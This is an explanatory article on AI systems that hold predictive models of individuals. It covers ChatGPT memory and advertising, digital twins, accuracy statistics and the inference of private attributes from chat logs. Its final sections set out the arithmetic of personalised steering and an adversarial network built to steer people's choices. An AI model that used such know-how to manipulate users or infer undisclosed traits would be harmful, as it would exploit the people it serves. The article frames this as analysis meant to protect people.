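# Protecting people from AI systems that can predict them

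## What it means for an AI system to have a predictive model of a person

A predictive model of a person is a system that uses information about that person to forecast their answers, choices or reactions. Lenders and advertisers built such models long before chatbots, mostly from structured records such as repayments and clicks. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can work from much less structured material, such as an interview, a folder of emails or a year of conversation. An assistant also talks to the person it models, so a single system can store the information, make the forecast and act on it.

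Suppose a user with months of past chats asks ChatGPT to plan a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new memory system, shows two answers to that request. The answer without memory is a standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and a garden or a beach. The other uses details from earlier travel planning: this user enjoys wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. Both answers include the Cloud Forest, an indoor garden. Without memory, ChatGPT lists it among things to book. With memory, ChatGPT acknowledges that it is the obvious tourist choice but uses the stored details to argue for it, recommending it to this user as photogenic and climate-controlled.

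The steps behind that sentence form a loop. The system uses the earlier chats as data to build a model of the user, which here is a written summary of tastes and constraints. From the model, it predicts that this person will probably like a cool, photogenic garden and dislike a cramped food stall. It then chooses what to recommend, what to leave out and which reasons to give. The user books, argues or ignores the advice, and that response enters the chat history as data for the next summary.

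The prediction in this loop can be implicit in how the model generates text, without existing as a separate number. The goal of the wording matters more than whether the prediction is explicit. In the evaluation that OpenAI describes, an answer scores well if it correctly uses the relevant facts about the user. A system scored on bookings could use the same facts to search for the sentence that this user would find hardest to refuse.

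### Trait, forecast and influence

People who say that an AI "knows" someone tend to conflate three activities: inferring a trait, forecasting a response and influencing a response. Advertising in ChatGPT involves all three, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes it in enough detail to tell them apart. To keep advertisements away from minors, the company infers a trait, the user's age, from signals that include account age, typical hours of use and general topics of conversation. It selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes", which requires forecasting how the user will respond to a given advertisement. Influence occurs only if the advertisement appears under an answer and leads the user to do something that he or she would not otherwise have done.

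Let *x* be the information about a person, *a* an action the system could take and *y* the person's response. Trait inference estimates some property *t* of the person from *x*. Forecasting estimates P(*y* | *x*, *a*), the probability of each response given that information and action. A system that steers compares these forecasts across the available actions and picks the one with the best expected result, by a measure its owner has set. Influence has occurred only if *y* differs from what it would have been under another action.

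Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. A recruiter's software may describe a candidate's temperament correctly but fail to predict how the candidate will handle a dispute six months into the job. A shop may correctly predict a purchase without influencing it, because the customer was going to buy anyway. Advertisers use the term "incrementality" for the purchases that an advertisement causes, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring experiments across geographic areas to measure it. A shop can also influence customers without a model of any of them, for example by cutting prices for everyone. Researchers have begun to test these activities separately. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks for AI models, scores trait inference and behaviour prediction as distinct capabilities.

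### Three ways to build the model

The simplest method is to put a description of the person into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer questioned each participant for about two hours on subjects from their life story to their views on current social issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in short experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers put their interview transcript in the prompt, told the model to imitate them and asked a question whose real answer had been withheld. The output is a choice, such as one of the options on the General Social Survey, a widely used US questionnaire.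 For 200 participants, the researchers also collected a probability for every option. A language model set up to answer as a particular real person would is called a digital twin. The researchers also built versions from less information, such as demographics alone or a paragraph the participant had written.

A profile in the prompt can also shape a reply *to* the person. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, a language model turned each person's intake survey into a short written persona. A score of four out of five, for example, might become "often stays on task". The persona was added to the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot gave advice fitted to it. Another group's chatbot received, instead of the survey, a running summary of the person's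 earlier sessions, which the researchers regenerated at the end of each day.

That running summary is a small version of the second method, stored memory. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, mostly saved things that users told it to remember. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which compiles memories from the chat history without any request. The 2026 version also updates them as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the inputs can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve a response, and uses it to tailor an answer or a web search.

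A retrieved memory resembles the interview transcript because it is added to the model's context and does not change the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). The two differ in what the person knew when supplying the data. Park's participants knew they were giving a research interview, whereas a ChatGPT user typed each message to get something done and the profile accumulated as a by-product.

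Fine-tuning, the third method, does change the weights. It continues training an existing language model on specialised text, in this case records of people's choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) used Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, written in ordinary language. The model was scored only on the words that recorded a participant's response, so it learned to respond as a participant would.

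Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, used a wider range of data for their model, Chiron. They trained and evaluated it on 288,307 person records drawn from questionnaires, essays, social-media posts and experiments. In one kind of example, the model is given a person's survey answers about family and work and has to predict how that person answered a question on whether cheating on taxes is ever justifiable. For blogs that came with no questionnaire, the researchers hid one of the blogger's habits and trained the model to pick it out of several options.

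Fine-tuning teaches a model patterns across many people, but the model still needs information about the individual in its prompt. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers, then gave it other participants' interviews and surveys and had it predict their answers.

### Explicit and implicit profiles

A persona, a transcript and a memory summary are explicit profiles, made of text that the person they describe could in principle read, dispute and delete. An implicit profile exists only as a pattern of activity inside a network while the network processes someone's words.

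Chiron shows how much a system can do with the implicit kind. Ye and colleagues took the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers the network has computed by the time it reaches the end of a person's records, and trained an added component to convert that list directly into scores on 109 psychological constructs. The system does not write down a rating for, say, anxiety, or any other description of the person along the way. Because the researchers trained Chiron to organise its hidden state for this purpose, their work does not settle how much an ordinary assistant's internal activity encodes about its users. Researchers can study that question with probes, small classifiers that read a property such as apparent age from a model's internal activity.

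Even an explicit profile may be incomplete. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that it does not display individually. Turning memory off does not delete old chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. An implicit profile has no entry to delete, and the pattern forms again whenever the same text passes through the network.

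### From Facebook Likes to language models

In the best-known early work, from 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel analysed the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers who had supplied personal details and taken psychological tests through an application called myPersonality. They compressed the table of people and Likes into a smaller number of dimensions, then fitted a separate statistical model to predict each trait. Four years later, Sandra Matz and colleagues went beyond predicting traits and tried to influence people, using Likes to target more and less extraverted people with differently worded advertisements.

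Work of this kind needed fresh data for every outcome. To predict extraversion, for example, a researcher needed people whose extraversion had already been measured. General-purpose language models removed that requirement. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) traces the newer research to the "silicon samples" of Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who prompted a language model with a survey respondent's background and collected its answers. Interview-based simulations followed. Anyone with such a simulation can ask it a new question without data on how other people answered.

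Fine-tuning has since brought back the measured outcomes as an optional improvement. Some of the records are the same, since Chiron's training data include material from myPersonality.

### Who holds such models in 2026

Assistants are the most familiar AI systems that hold predictive models of people. More than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and Google's Gemini has a feature called personal context. The OpenAI announcement also says that over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns in ChatGPT, eight months after testing began, and that the service is available in 89 countries. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are selected. One step converts the context of the conversation into search queries and numerical representations and looks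 for matching ads. In another, a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. These steps run separately from the system that writes the reply.

OpenAI says advertisers do not see the chats or memories and receive only aggregate figures. So OpenAI keeps the predictive model, and advertisers pay to use it. Newsroom America reports that new integrations also make it easier for advertisers to send conversion data, meaning records of purchases and similar results, to OpenAI's advertising system.

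Retailers can get data for predicting customers from their loyalty schemes. PYMNTS's *Loyalty Data Is Now AI's Favorite Currency* (2026) describes companies feeding purchase histories and stated preferences into systems that predict in real time what a customer wants. Nordqvist's *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (2026) reports a trial with about 330,000 customers in which a bank used digital twins to help personalise financial offers. Response rates rose for two kinds of offer, but the trial compared whole marketing processes and could not isolate the AI's contribution.

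Other firms sell the forecasts themselves. Simile, a startup whose "agentic twins" of real consumers answer surveys for client companies, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). A survey twin raises different concerns from a bank's twin, which helps decide what the bank will send to the customer it models. The survey twin informs a decision about products for everybody, and the person behind it may never notice any effect.

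Thorsten-4, which the New York company millionways launched in November 2026, focuses even more closely on the individual. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) explains that clients can supply interview transcripts, emails or chats and receive an assessment of 50 traits along with simulated reactions to different scenarios. Millionways offers the system for recruitment, sales, customer service and trading based on the language of company executives. The article points out that a caller who agrees to a recording for quality assurance has little reason to expect the firm to infer motives from it. Such tools are also becoming available to people other than paying clients, since Ye and colleagues have put Chiron's weights, code and data online.

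### Where protection can act

Protections can apply at any step from data to response, and a measure at one step can leave the others unchanged. The first step is to limit data. A ChatGPT user can disconnect Gmail or open an unpersonalised temporary chat, and a rule could forbid a company to infer certain attributes. Consent requirements also limit the use of data. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on an earlier version of the interview study, recommends consent and monitoring because the simulations hold sensitive data and can mimic individuals.

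A company can show people the model it holds about them and let them correct it, but some controls mostly change what the system says rather than what it stores. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again", for example, reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source.

Training, company policy and law can all limit how an AI system acts on its predictions about a person. Developers can train a model not to use its predictions against the user's interests. Companies can ban some uses, as OpenAI does by keeping advertisements away from conversations about health or politics, and legislators can prohibit manipulation or restrict pricing based on personal data. Telling people that a message was tailored to them also helps, because they can then discount it or look elsewhere.

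A system needs records of people's past responses to learn which approach works on whom. OpenAI keeps clicks on advertisements out of ChatGPT's memory, but it can still use them to choose the next advertisement if personalised advertising is switched on.

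## How accurately AI systems predict individuals

The same predictions about individuals can look excellent by one measure and close to worthless by another. Most published claims are based on raw accuracy, accuracy relative to people's own consistency, or correlation across people.

Raw accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecast matches the person's answer. For answers on a scale, researchers often give partial credit. They divide the distance between forecast and answer by the length of the scale and subtract the result from 1. If someone picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the forecast scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Partial credit makes every method look good, even random guessing, because a guess rarely misses by the whole length of the scale.

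Relative accuracy adjusts for people's inconsistency. When researchers repeat a question after two weeks, some participants change their answer, and a model can hardly predict those changes. Researchers therefore divide the model's raw accuracy by test-retest agreement, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If a model matches 60% of the answers and people match 80% of their own, the model's relative accuracy is 75%. The adjustment is fair, but it always raises the figure, and readers easily mistake the result for raw accuracy.

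A model can do well on both measures just by predicting how people in general answer. Correlation across people removes that advantage by comparing, one question at a time, how the model ranks individuals with how they really rank. A value of 1 means that forecasts and answers rise together perfectly, and a model that predicts the same answer for everybody gets no credit. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two people of similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given more information might predict 3 and 5. Every forecast is off by one point, so the two models are equally accurate, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

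The measures can diverge widely on real survey questions. Park and colleagues report results for each question from an earlier run of their interview simulations, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. On whether a police officer may strike a citizen who has been verbally abusive, the simulations matched 94% of participants' answers, as often as participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. But the correlation across people was −0.01. Almost everyone gives the same answer to that question, so the simulations could be right nearly every time without identifying the people who answer differently. When participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, the simulations matched the exact point only 55% of the time, but the correlation was 0.84. The simulations were often one point off but ranked people in largely the right order.

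### What a digital twin adds to a guess

Peng and 22 co-authors, most of them at Columbia University, tested digital twins on questions that were new to both the twins and the participants. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on biased judgment. The team invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article on social media or the likelihood of applying for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the outcomes and the main measures. As each participant's twin, GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

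Peng and colleagues compared these twins with three simpler alternatives: random answers, the same model given no information about the person, and the same model given 14 demographic facts.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy (with partial credit) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model given demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
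| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than that of random answers, which score 0.629. A model given no information about the person achieves 0.105 of that improvement, or 88%. The difference in accuracy between the full twins and twins given only demographics is too small to distinguish from chance.

The twins look better when judged by correlation. The extra answers raised the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so they did help the model tell people apart, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The gain was large for some outcomes. On one question about lacking control, the full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The average correlation is still low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. If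 forecasts and answers both follow bell-shaped distributions, a model with a correlation of 0.20 can correctly place someone above or below the median about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The team also tried other base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best average correlation from any setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its output randomness set to zero. A summary a tenth as long as a person's full record worked about as well as the record itself.

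Earlier results for digital twins from this dataset looked better. When Olivier Toubia and colleagues introduced Twin-2K-500, they reported that the twins predicted held-out answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. They did not compare the twins with a model that had only demographics, so it was unclear how close to 88% a generic guess would have come.

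### What interviews and surveys add

The best evidence that rich personal data do improve individual prediction comes from Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 plays each participant and answers 150 core questions from the General Social Survey. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the participant's. The table gives the raw figures, followed by the same figures divided by test-retest agreement, which is how often participants repeated their own answers when asked again. The last column uses a stricter scale, on which always choosing the sample's most common answer scores zero and matching test-retest agreement scores 100%.

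| Source of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Relative to retest | Share of the way from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
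| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A company that simulated people from demographics alone could truthfully advertise 76% relative accuracy, even though it would have learned almost nothing about any individual. Simulations that use interviews and surveys achieve two-thirds of the improvement over demographics alone that knowledge of the individual could provide. This gain is large and does not depend on generous scoring.

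The fine-tuned model had an extra advantage because it had seen other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting. This helped little without good information about the individual. The same model fine-tuned on demographics reached only 62.2%. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, scored 72.6% when trained on other participants' answers, about the same as Claude with interviews and surveys. So the language model's main advantage over older methods is convenience rather than accuracy, since it can predict answers to a new question that nobody in the study has answered yet.

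Many readers know this work for the 85% figure in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, an early version of the paper. It means that the interview simulations reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, points out that this is relative accuracy, not a raw match rate. Simulations based on demographics scored about 70% on the same measure. In another version, Park and colleagues gave 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 86% for both together. Part of the later change comes from the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o whichever data it received.

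A simulation built on an interview could repeat the participant's answers if the interview included the survey questions. Park and colleagues therefore screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions. Predicting answers to the remaining questions involves both retrieval and inference. Participants state the answer to about one scored question in ten during the interview, usually while talking about something else. For about four in ten, the interview contains information from which the model could infer the answer. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work.

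The model can make these predictions from much less than two hours of talk. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removes the person's manner of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%. Most of the predictive value therefore comes from a limited number of facts and opinions, which an assistant could also accumulate in its memory.

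Richer data did not help predict what people do when money is at stake, as in the dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum with another. Park and colleagues put all choices in their five economic games on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Simulations based on demographics were off by 0.27 and those based on interviews and surveys by 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the sample average for everybody. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. In the GPT-4o run, the correlation across people between predicted and actual choices was between 0.03 and 0.12 for the five games. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal what people value and how they see themselves, but not how those values hold up against material incentives.

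Three of the authors co-founded Simile, the company that sells survey twins, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

### Who the twins get wrong

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in their twins' answers. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from its own human's, by 0.175 from the uninformed model's, and by only 0.132 from that of a model given only the person's demographics. The researchers interpret this closeness to the demographic model as stereotyping. The third distortion, which they call representation bias, is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and religious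 attendance.

The twins also differed from the people they imitated in consistent ways. They were more inclined to believe that people can be trusted, more accepting of algorithms in hiring and less bothered by targeted advertising. They also answered factual questions almost perfectly and made fewer of the usual errors of judgment. In a new experiment, for example, they did not show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. But they showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment, probably because the published result was in the model's training data.

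Park and colleagues tested their own simulations for the same distortions. Simulations given only demographics showed the same pattern the Columbia group had found. They agreed with a generic simulation, which knew nothing about the person, 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73%. The spread of answers grew from 70% of the human spread to 87%, and the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 points, which is about the gap in participants' own consistency. Better data roughly halved most of the distortions but did not reduce hyper-rationality. In the economic games, the simulations still leaned towards whatever choice earned the most money.

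### Why the two studies disagree

Some papers report that AI systems predict individuals rather well, and others that they barely do better than a stereotype. Part of the disagreement is statistical. Park and colleagues' headline correlations for personality compare each participant's five predicted trait scores with their five real ones. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, for example, so a model can do well on this measure by predicting a typical profile for everyone. Simulations from demographics reach a correlation of 0.73, yet their average error is 0.65 points on a five-point scale, exactly the error from assigning everyone the sample average.

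The same forecasts give lower correlations when each trait is compared across people than when each person's whole trait profile is compared. In the GPT-4o run, the interview simulations matched people's trait profiles with an average correlation of 0.54 to 0.78, depending on the age group. For single traits across people, the correlations ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.68 for neuroticism.

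Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same split inside the Twin-2K-500 data. They built twins with several other models and tested them on 17 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, close to the original result. Correlations within a person's profile were medium to large. But most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than those from random answers.

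The choice of statistic does not fully explain why the results differ. The GPT-4o simulations had an average correlation across people of 0.35 on the General Social Survey's 13 questions about confidence in institutions such as Congress, the press and medicine. This is well above the Columbia average. Using Claude Opus 5.5 and both kinds of data, Park and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, compared with 0.76 between participants' own answers on two occasions.

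Differences in the questions probably explain the rest of the gap. The General Social Survey covers people's circumstances and long-held attitudes in areas such as religion, family, work and politics, and so does a life-story interview. Peng and colleagues asked for reactions to new material, often in areas that the 500 earlier questions had not covered. A person's score on a personality test only weakly predicts whether they will share a given news story. Zhang and Ma found support for this explanation when they varied the information their twins received. A small selection of closely related questions predicted personality answers nearly as well as the full record, and demographics alone did much worse. A system with a few relevant facts about someone can therefore predict them better than a system with a lot of irrelevant information.

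Newer models may raise the Columbia figures somewhat, but they are unlikely to close the gap alone. Peng and colleagues gained little from switching models, and Claude Opus 5.5 improved all of Park and colleagues' simulations by similar amounts, including the uninformative ones.

### Models trained on human behaviour

A general-purpose chatbot is trained to be helpful and agreeable, which makes it worse at imitating people who are neither. Some researchers therefore train models on records of human behaviour. The best-known of these models is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of choices people made in laboratory experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants not in its training data better than the specialised models that psychologists had written for particular experiments.

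Centaur mostly predicts a person's next move in a task from their earlier moves in the same task. Later work makes this ability look less unusual and more limited. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, a model with 0.6 billion parameters can match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on familiar experiments. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the paper's 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been trained on human choices. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

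Ye and colleagues tested Chiron, the model with the wider range of training data, on withheld answers in 29 domains. It picked the correct answer 50.4% of the time. Given the same records, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were correct between 39.3% and 41.8% of the time.

Much of that lead depends on familiarity with the questionnaires. In the 25 domains used in its prediction training, Chiron beat the best competing model by almost ten points. In the four domains the researchers left out, it scored 39.1%, compared with 37.0% for the best competitor. The comparison also includes only other language models. Without the score for always choosing the most common answer, or for people's own consistency, readers can't convert the 50.4% into the kind of ratio that Park and colleagues' data allow.

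Ye and colleagues also tested how well Chiron infers people's psychological traits from their writing. Across five collections of posts and essays, its scores had an average correlation of 0.39 with the writers' own questionnaire results, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the frontier models. By the same conversion as before, a correlation of 0.39 would put a writer on the correct side of the median about 63% of the time. The scores also clustered towards the middle. On one collection of Reddit posts, Chiron's ratings varied 57% as much as people's self-ratings, and the frontier models' ratings about 40% as much.

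This pull toward the average matters most for people who are far from it. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. They then repeated the test without any posts. For openness to experience, GPT-4 with the posts had an average error of 0.50 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample. Two small open models had an error of only 0.47 without any posts, because their default answers happened to suit this group of users.

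When Di Cursi and colleagues split the users by their true openness scores, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the highest quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. This pattern explains the model's average error, since it mostly described everyone as fairly open, which was true of most of them. Posts sometimes helped. For example, they cut Llama 3.1's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. But the benefit was irregular, and longer texts did not reliably reduce the error. The sample is small and the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact errors are a poor guide to current systems. The test design is still useful, because running a model without the personal data is an easy way to find out whether the data made any difference.

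### What chat logs give away

Predicting how someone will answer a new question is hard, but it is often easier to work out who they are from what they have already written. AI assistants hold a lot of such writing. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Before filtering, the donated histories contained 1.24 million messages, 34.5% of which included personal information. Users rarely stated their age or gender outright, but they mentioned their jobs, habits and moods while asking for help.

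The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, then inferred three attributes from the remaining messages. The table shows F1 scores, which reflect both how often the model is right when it assigns someone to a group and what share of that group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1.

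| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Language model | Median share of history needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Age bracket (four options) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 70% |

For users the model got right, the last column gives the point from which its answer stayed correct. The smallest portion tested was 5%, so the model may be able to predict gender and country even sooner. Country is the least surprising result, because the language of the conversations remained in the data and in this sample someone who writes Portuguese is almost certainly Brazilian. The language model was hardly better at predicting age than the conventional classifier.

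Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's written justifications and found that it relied on stereotypes. It associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and current interests with young people. As a result, it correctly identified only half of the women and missed nearly half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A few per cent of a chat history is enough to reveal an attribute when a person fits the stereotype, but the system may hold a confident and false profile of someone who does not.

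For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers could compare ChatGPT logs with search and video histories. The chats were the best source for predicting education (F1 of 0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52), while searches were better for religion and income. The score of 0.88 for predicting gender from the chats can also mislead, because 174 of the 212 users were men and labelling everyone a man would score 0.74.

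In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a person's profile a single conversation about mental health reveals. From the most revealing of 240 conversations, GPT-5.4 correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including the user's age (43), sex, medical occupation, living situation (with her child), and diagnoses of anxiety and depression.

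All 240 conversations, including this one, were synthetic. Claude played the user, with a profile from a US health survey and instructions to treat personal details as private, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. The figure of 15 counts an attribute as correct if any of the model's three guesses was right. On its first guess, the model got 11 right. Across all conversations, it averaged 6.9 of the 21 attributes on the first guess and 8.5 with three. For some attributes, such as the psychological distress score, there are only three possible levels, so three different guesses must include the right answer.

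Wang and colleagues checked how realistic their synthetic conversations were by comparing them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The same method inferred an average of 9.0 attributes from a synthetic conversation and 9.1 from a real one. But the simulated users revealed depression and distress two to three times as often as real clients did, and revealed their age, sex and education much less often. The study therefore probably overstates how much a real chat reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about identity. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, and the average conversation had just 12 messages from the user.

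### What "highly accurate" can mean

AI systems are most accurate at predicting stable facts about someone's life. From an interview, GPT-4o correctly predicted marital status for 97% of participants and home ownership for 94%, with correlations across people above 0.9. Such facts tend to come up in any long conversation, so the model only has to extract them. Predictions of general outlook are the next most accurate. In the same run, the correlation for how religious people consider themselves was 0.79, slightly lower than for political views.

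Particular opinions are much harder to predict, even when a system has an accurate picture of the person's outlook. The correlation was 0.24 on whether most people can be trusted and 0.17 on whether the country spends too much or too little on space exploration. Participants' own answers to these questions were not very consistent, so part of the error is noise that no model could remove. The Columbia average of 0.20 is the best general estimate for reactions to unfamiliar material. For choices with real money at stake, forecasts that use more information about the person have not yet been more accurate than the group average.

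How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on its use. An employer who rejects a candidate because of a predicted temperament needs the prediction to be right about that candidate, and at a correlation of 0.39 it often will not be. A company that sends a million messages can benefit from predictions that are right only slightly more often than chance. If it can contact half of its customers, and picks them using predictions that put 56% of people on the correct side of the median, it reaches 560,000 of every million above-median customers, compared with 500,000 if it chose at random, even if it understands almost everyone on the list poorly.

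## How a predictive model is used to steer choices

A company that can predict who will respond to an offer can save money by contacting fewer people. It can also contact everyone and send each person the version with the best predicted result. Steering people this way involves the same calculation whether the system's owner wants them to buy something, keep using a product for another ten minutes or finish a course of antibiotics.

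Let *v*(*x*, *a*) be the result the owner can expect from taking action *a* with a person described by *x*. The gain from knowing the individual is then

*G* = average over people of [max over *a* of *v*(*x*, *a*)] − max over *a* of [average over people of *v*(*x*, *a*)]

The gain from personalizing is the average result when each person gets the action that works best on them, minus the average result when everyone gets the single action that works best overall.

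Suppose half the people have a 30% chance of responding to message 1 and a 10% chance of responding to message 2, and the other half have the reverse. If everyone gets the same message, 20% respond. If everyone gets the message they are more likely to respond to, 30% respond, so the possible gain, *G*, is 10 percentage points. A system that picks the right message 75% of the time gets 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%, which is half the possible gain. A system that is right only 56% of the time, roughly what a correlation of 0.20 allows, gets 21.2%, or 12,000 more responses per million messages than sending everyone the same one.

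If the same message is best for everyone, *G* is zero, however much people differ in other ways. Suppose message 1 gets a response from 30% of group A and 15% of group B, while message 2 gets a response from 10% of group A and 5% of group B. A model could predict quite well who will respond, but the owner would still have no reason to send different people different messages.

Imperfect matching can do worse than sending everyone the same message. If 80% of people respond better to message 1, sending it to everyone gets a 26% response rate, while matching people to messages with 75% accuracy gets 25%. A system that accounted for its error rate would therefore send everyone message 1.

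Health economists use the same quantity to decide when doctors should tailor treatment. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, call it the expected value of individualized care. For 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States, they estimated that choosing treatments by each patient's preferences would be worth about $70 million a year, compared with $0.7 million for finding out which treatment is best on average. Almost all of the $70 million disappeared when the choice ignored treatment costs. In medicine the gain is meant to go to the patient, but the formula includes only what the owner chooses to count.

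To calculate *G*, the owner has to know how people respond to different actions, and an ordinary forecast may not contain that information. *From algorithms to action*, a paper on medical prediction, gives the example of a model that accurately predicts shorter survival for lung cancer patients whose tumours grow faster. A doctor might use it to withhold palliative treatment from those patients. If fast-growing tumours respond well to the treatment, the doctor has made a worse decision because of an accurate forecast.

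### Training one network against another

In a game, a feed or a loyalty scheme, each action the system takes changes how the person will respond to the next one. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan developed a general method for steering people through such a sequence and tested it on volunteers.

In the first experiment, participants repeatedly picked one of two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they had not. Before each choice, a program decided whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. It was designed to make the participant choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. The program could not make the target pay more often, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. With equal rewards, one would expect people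 to choose the target about half the time.

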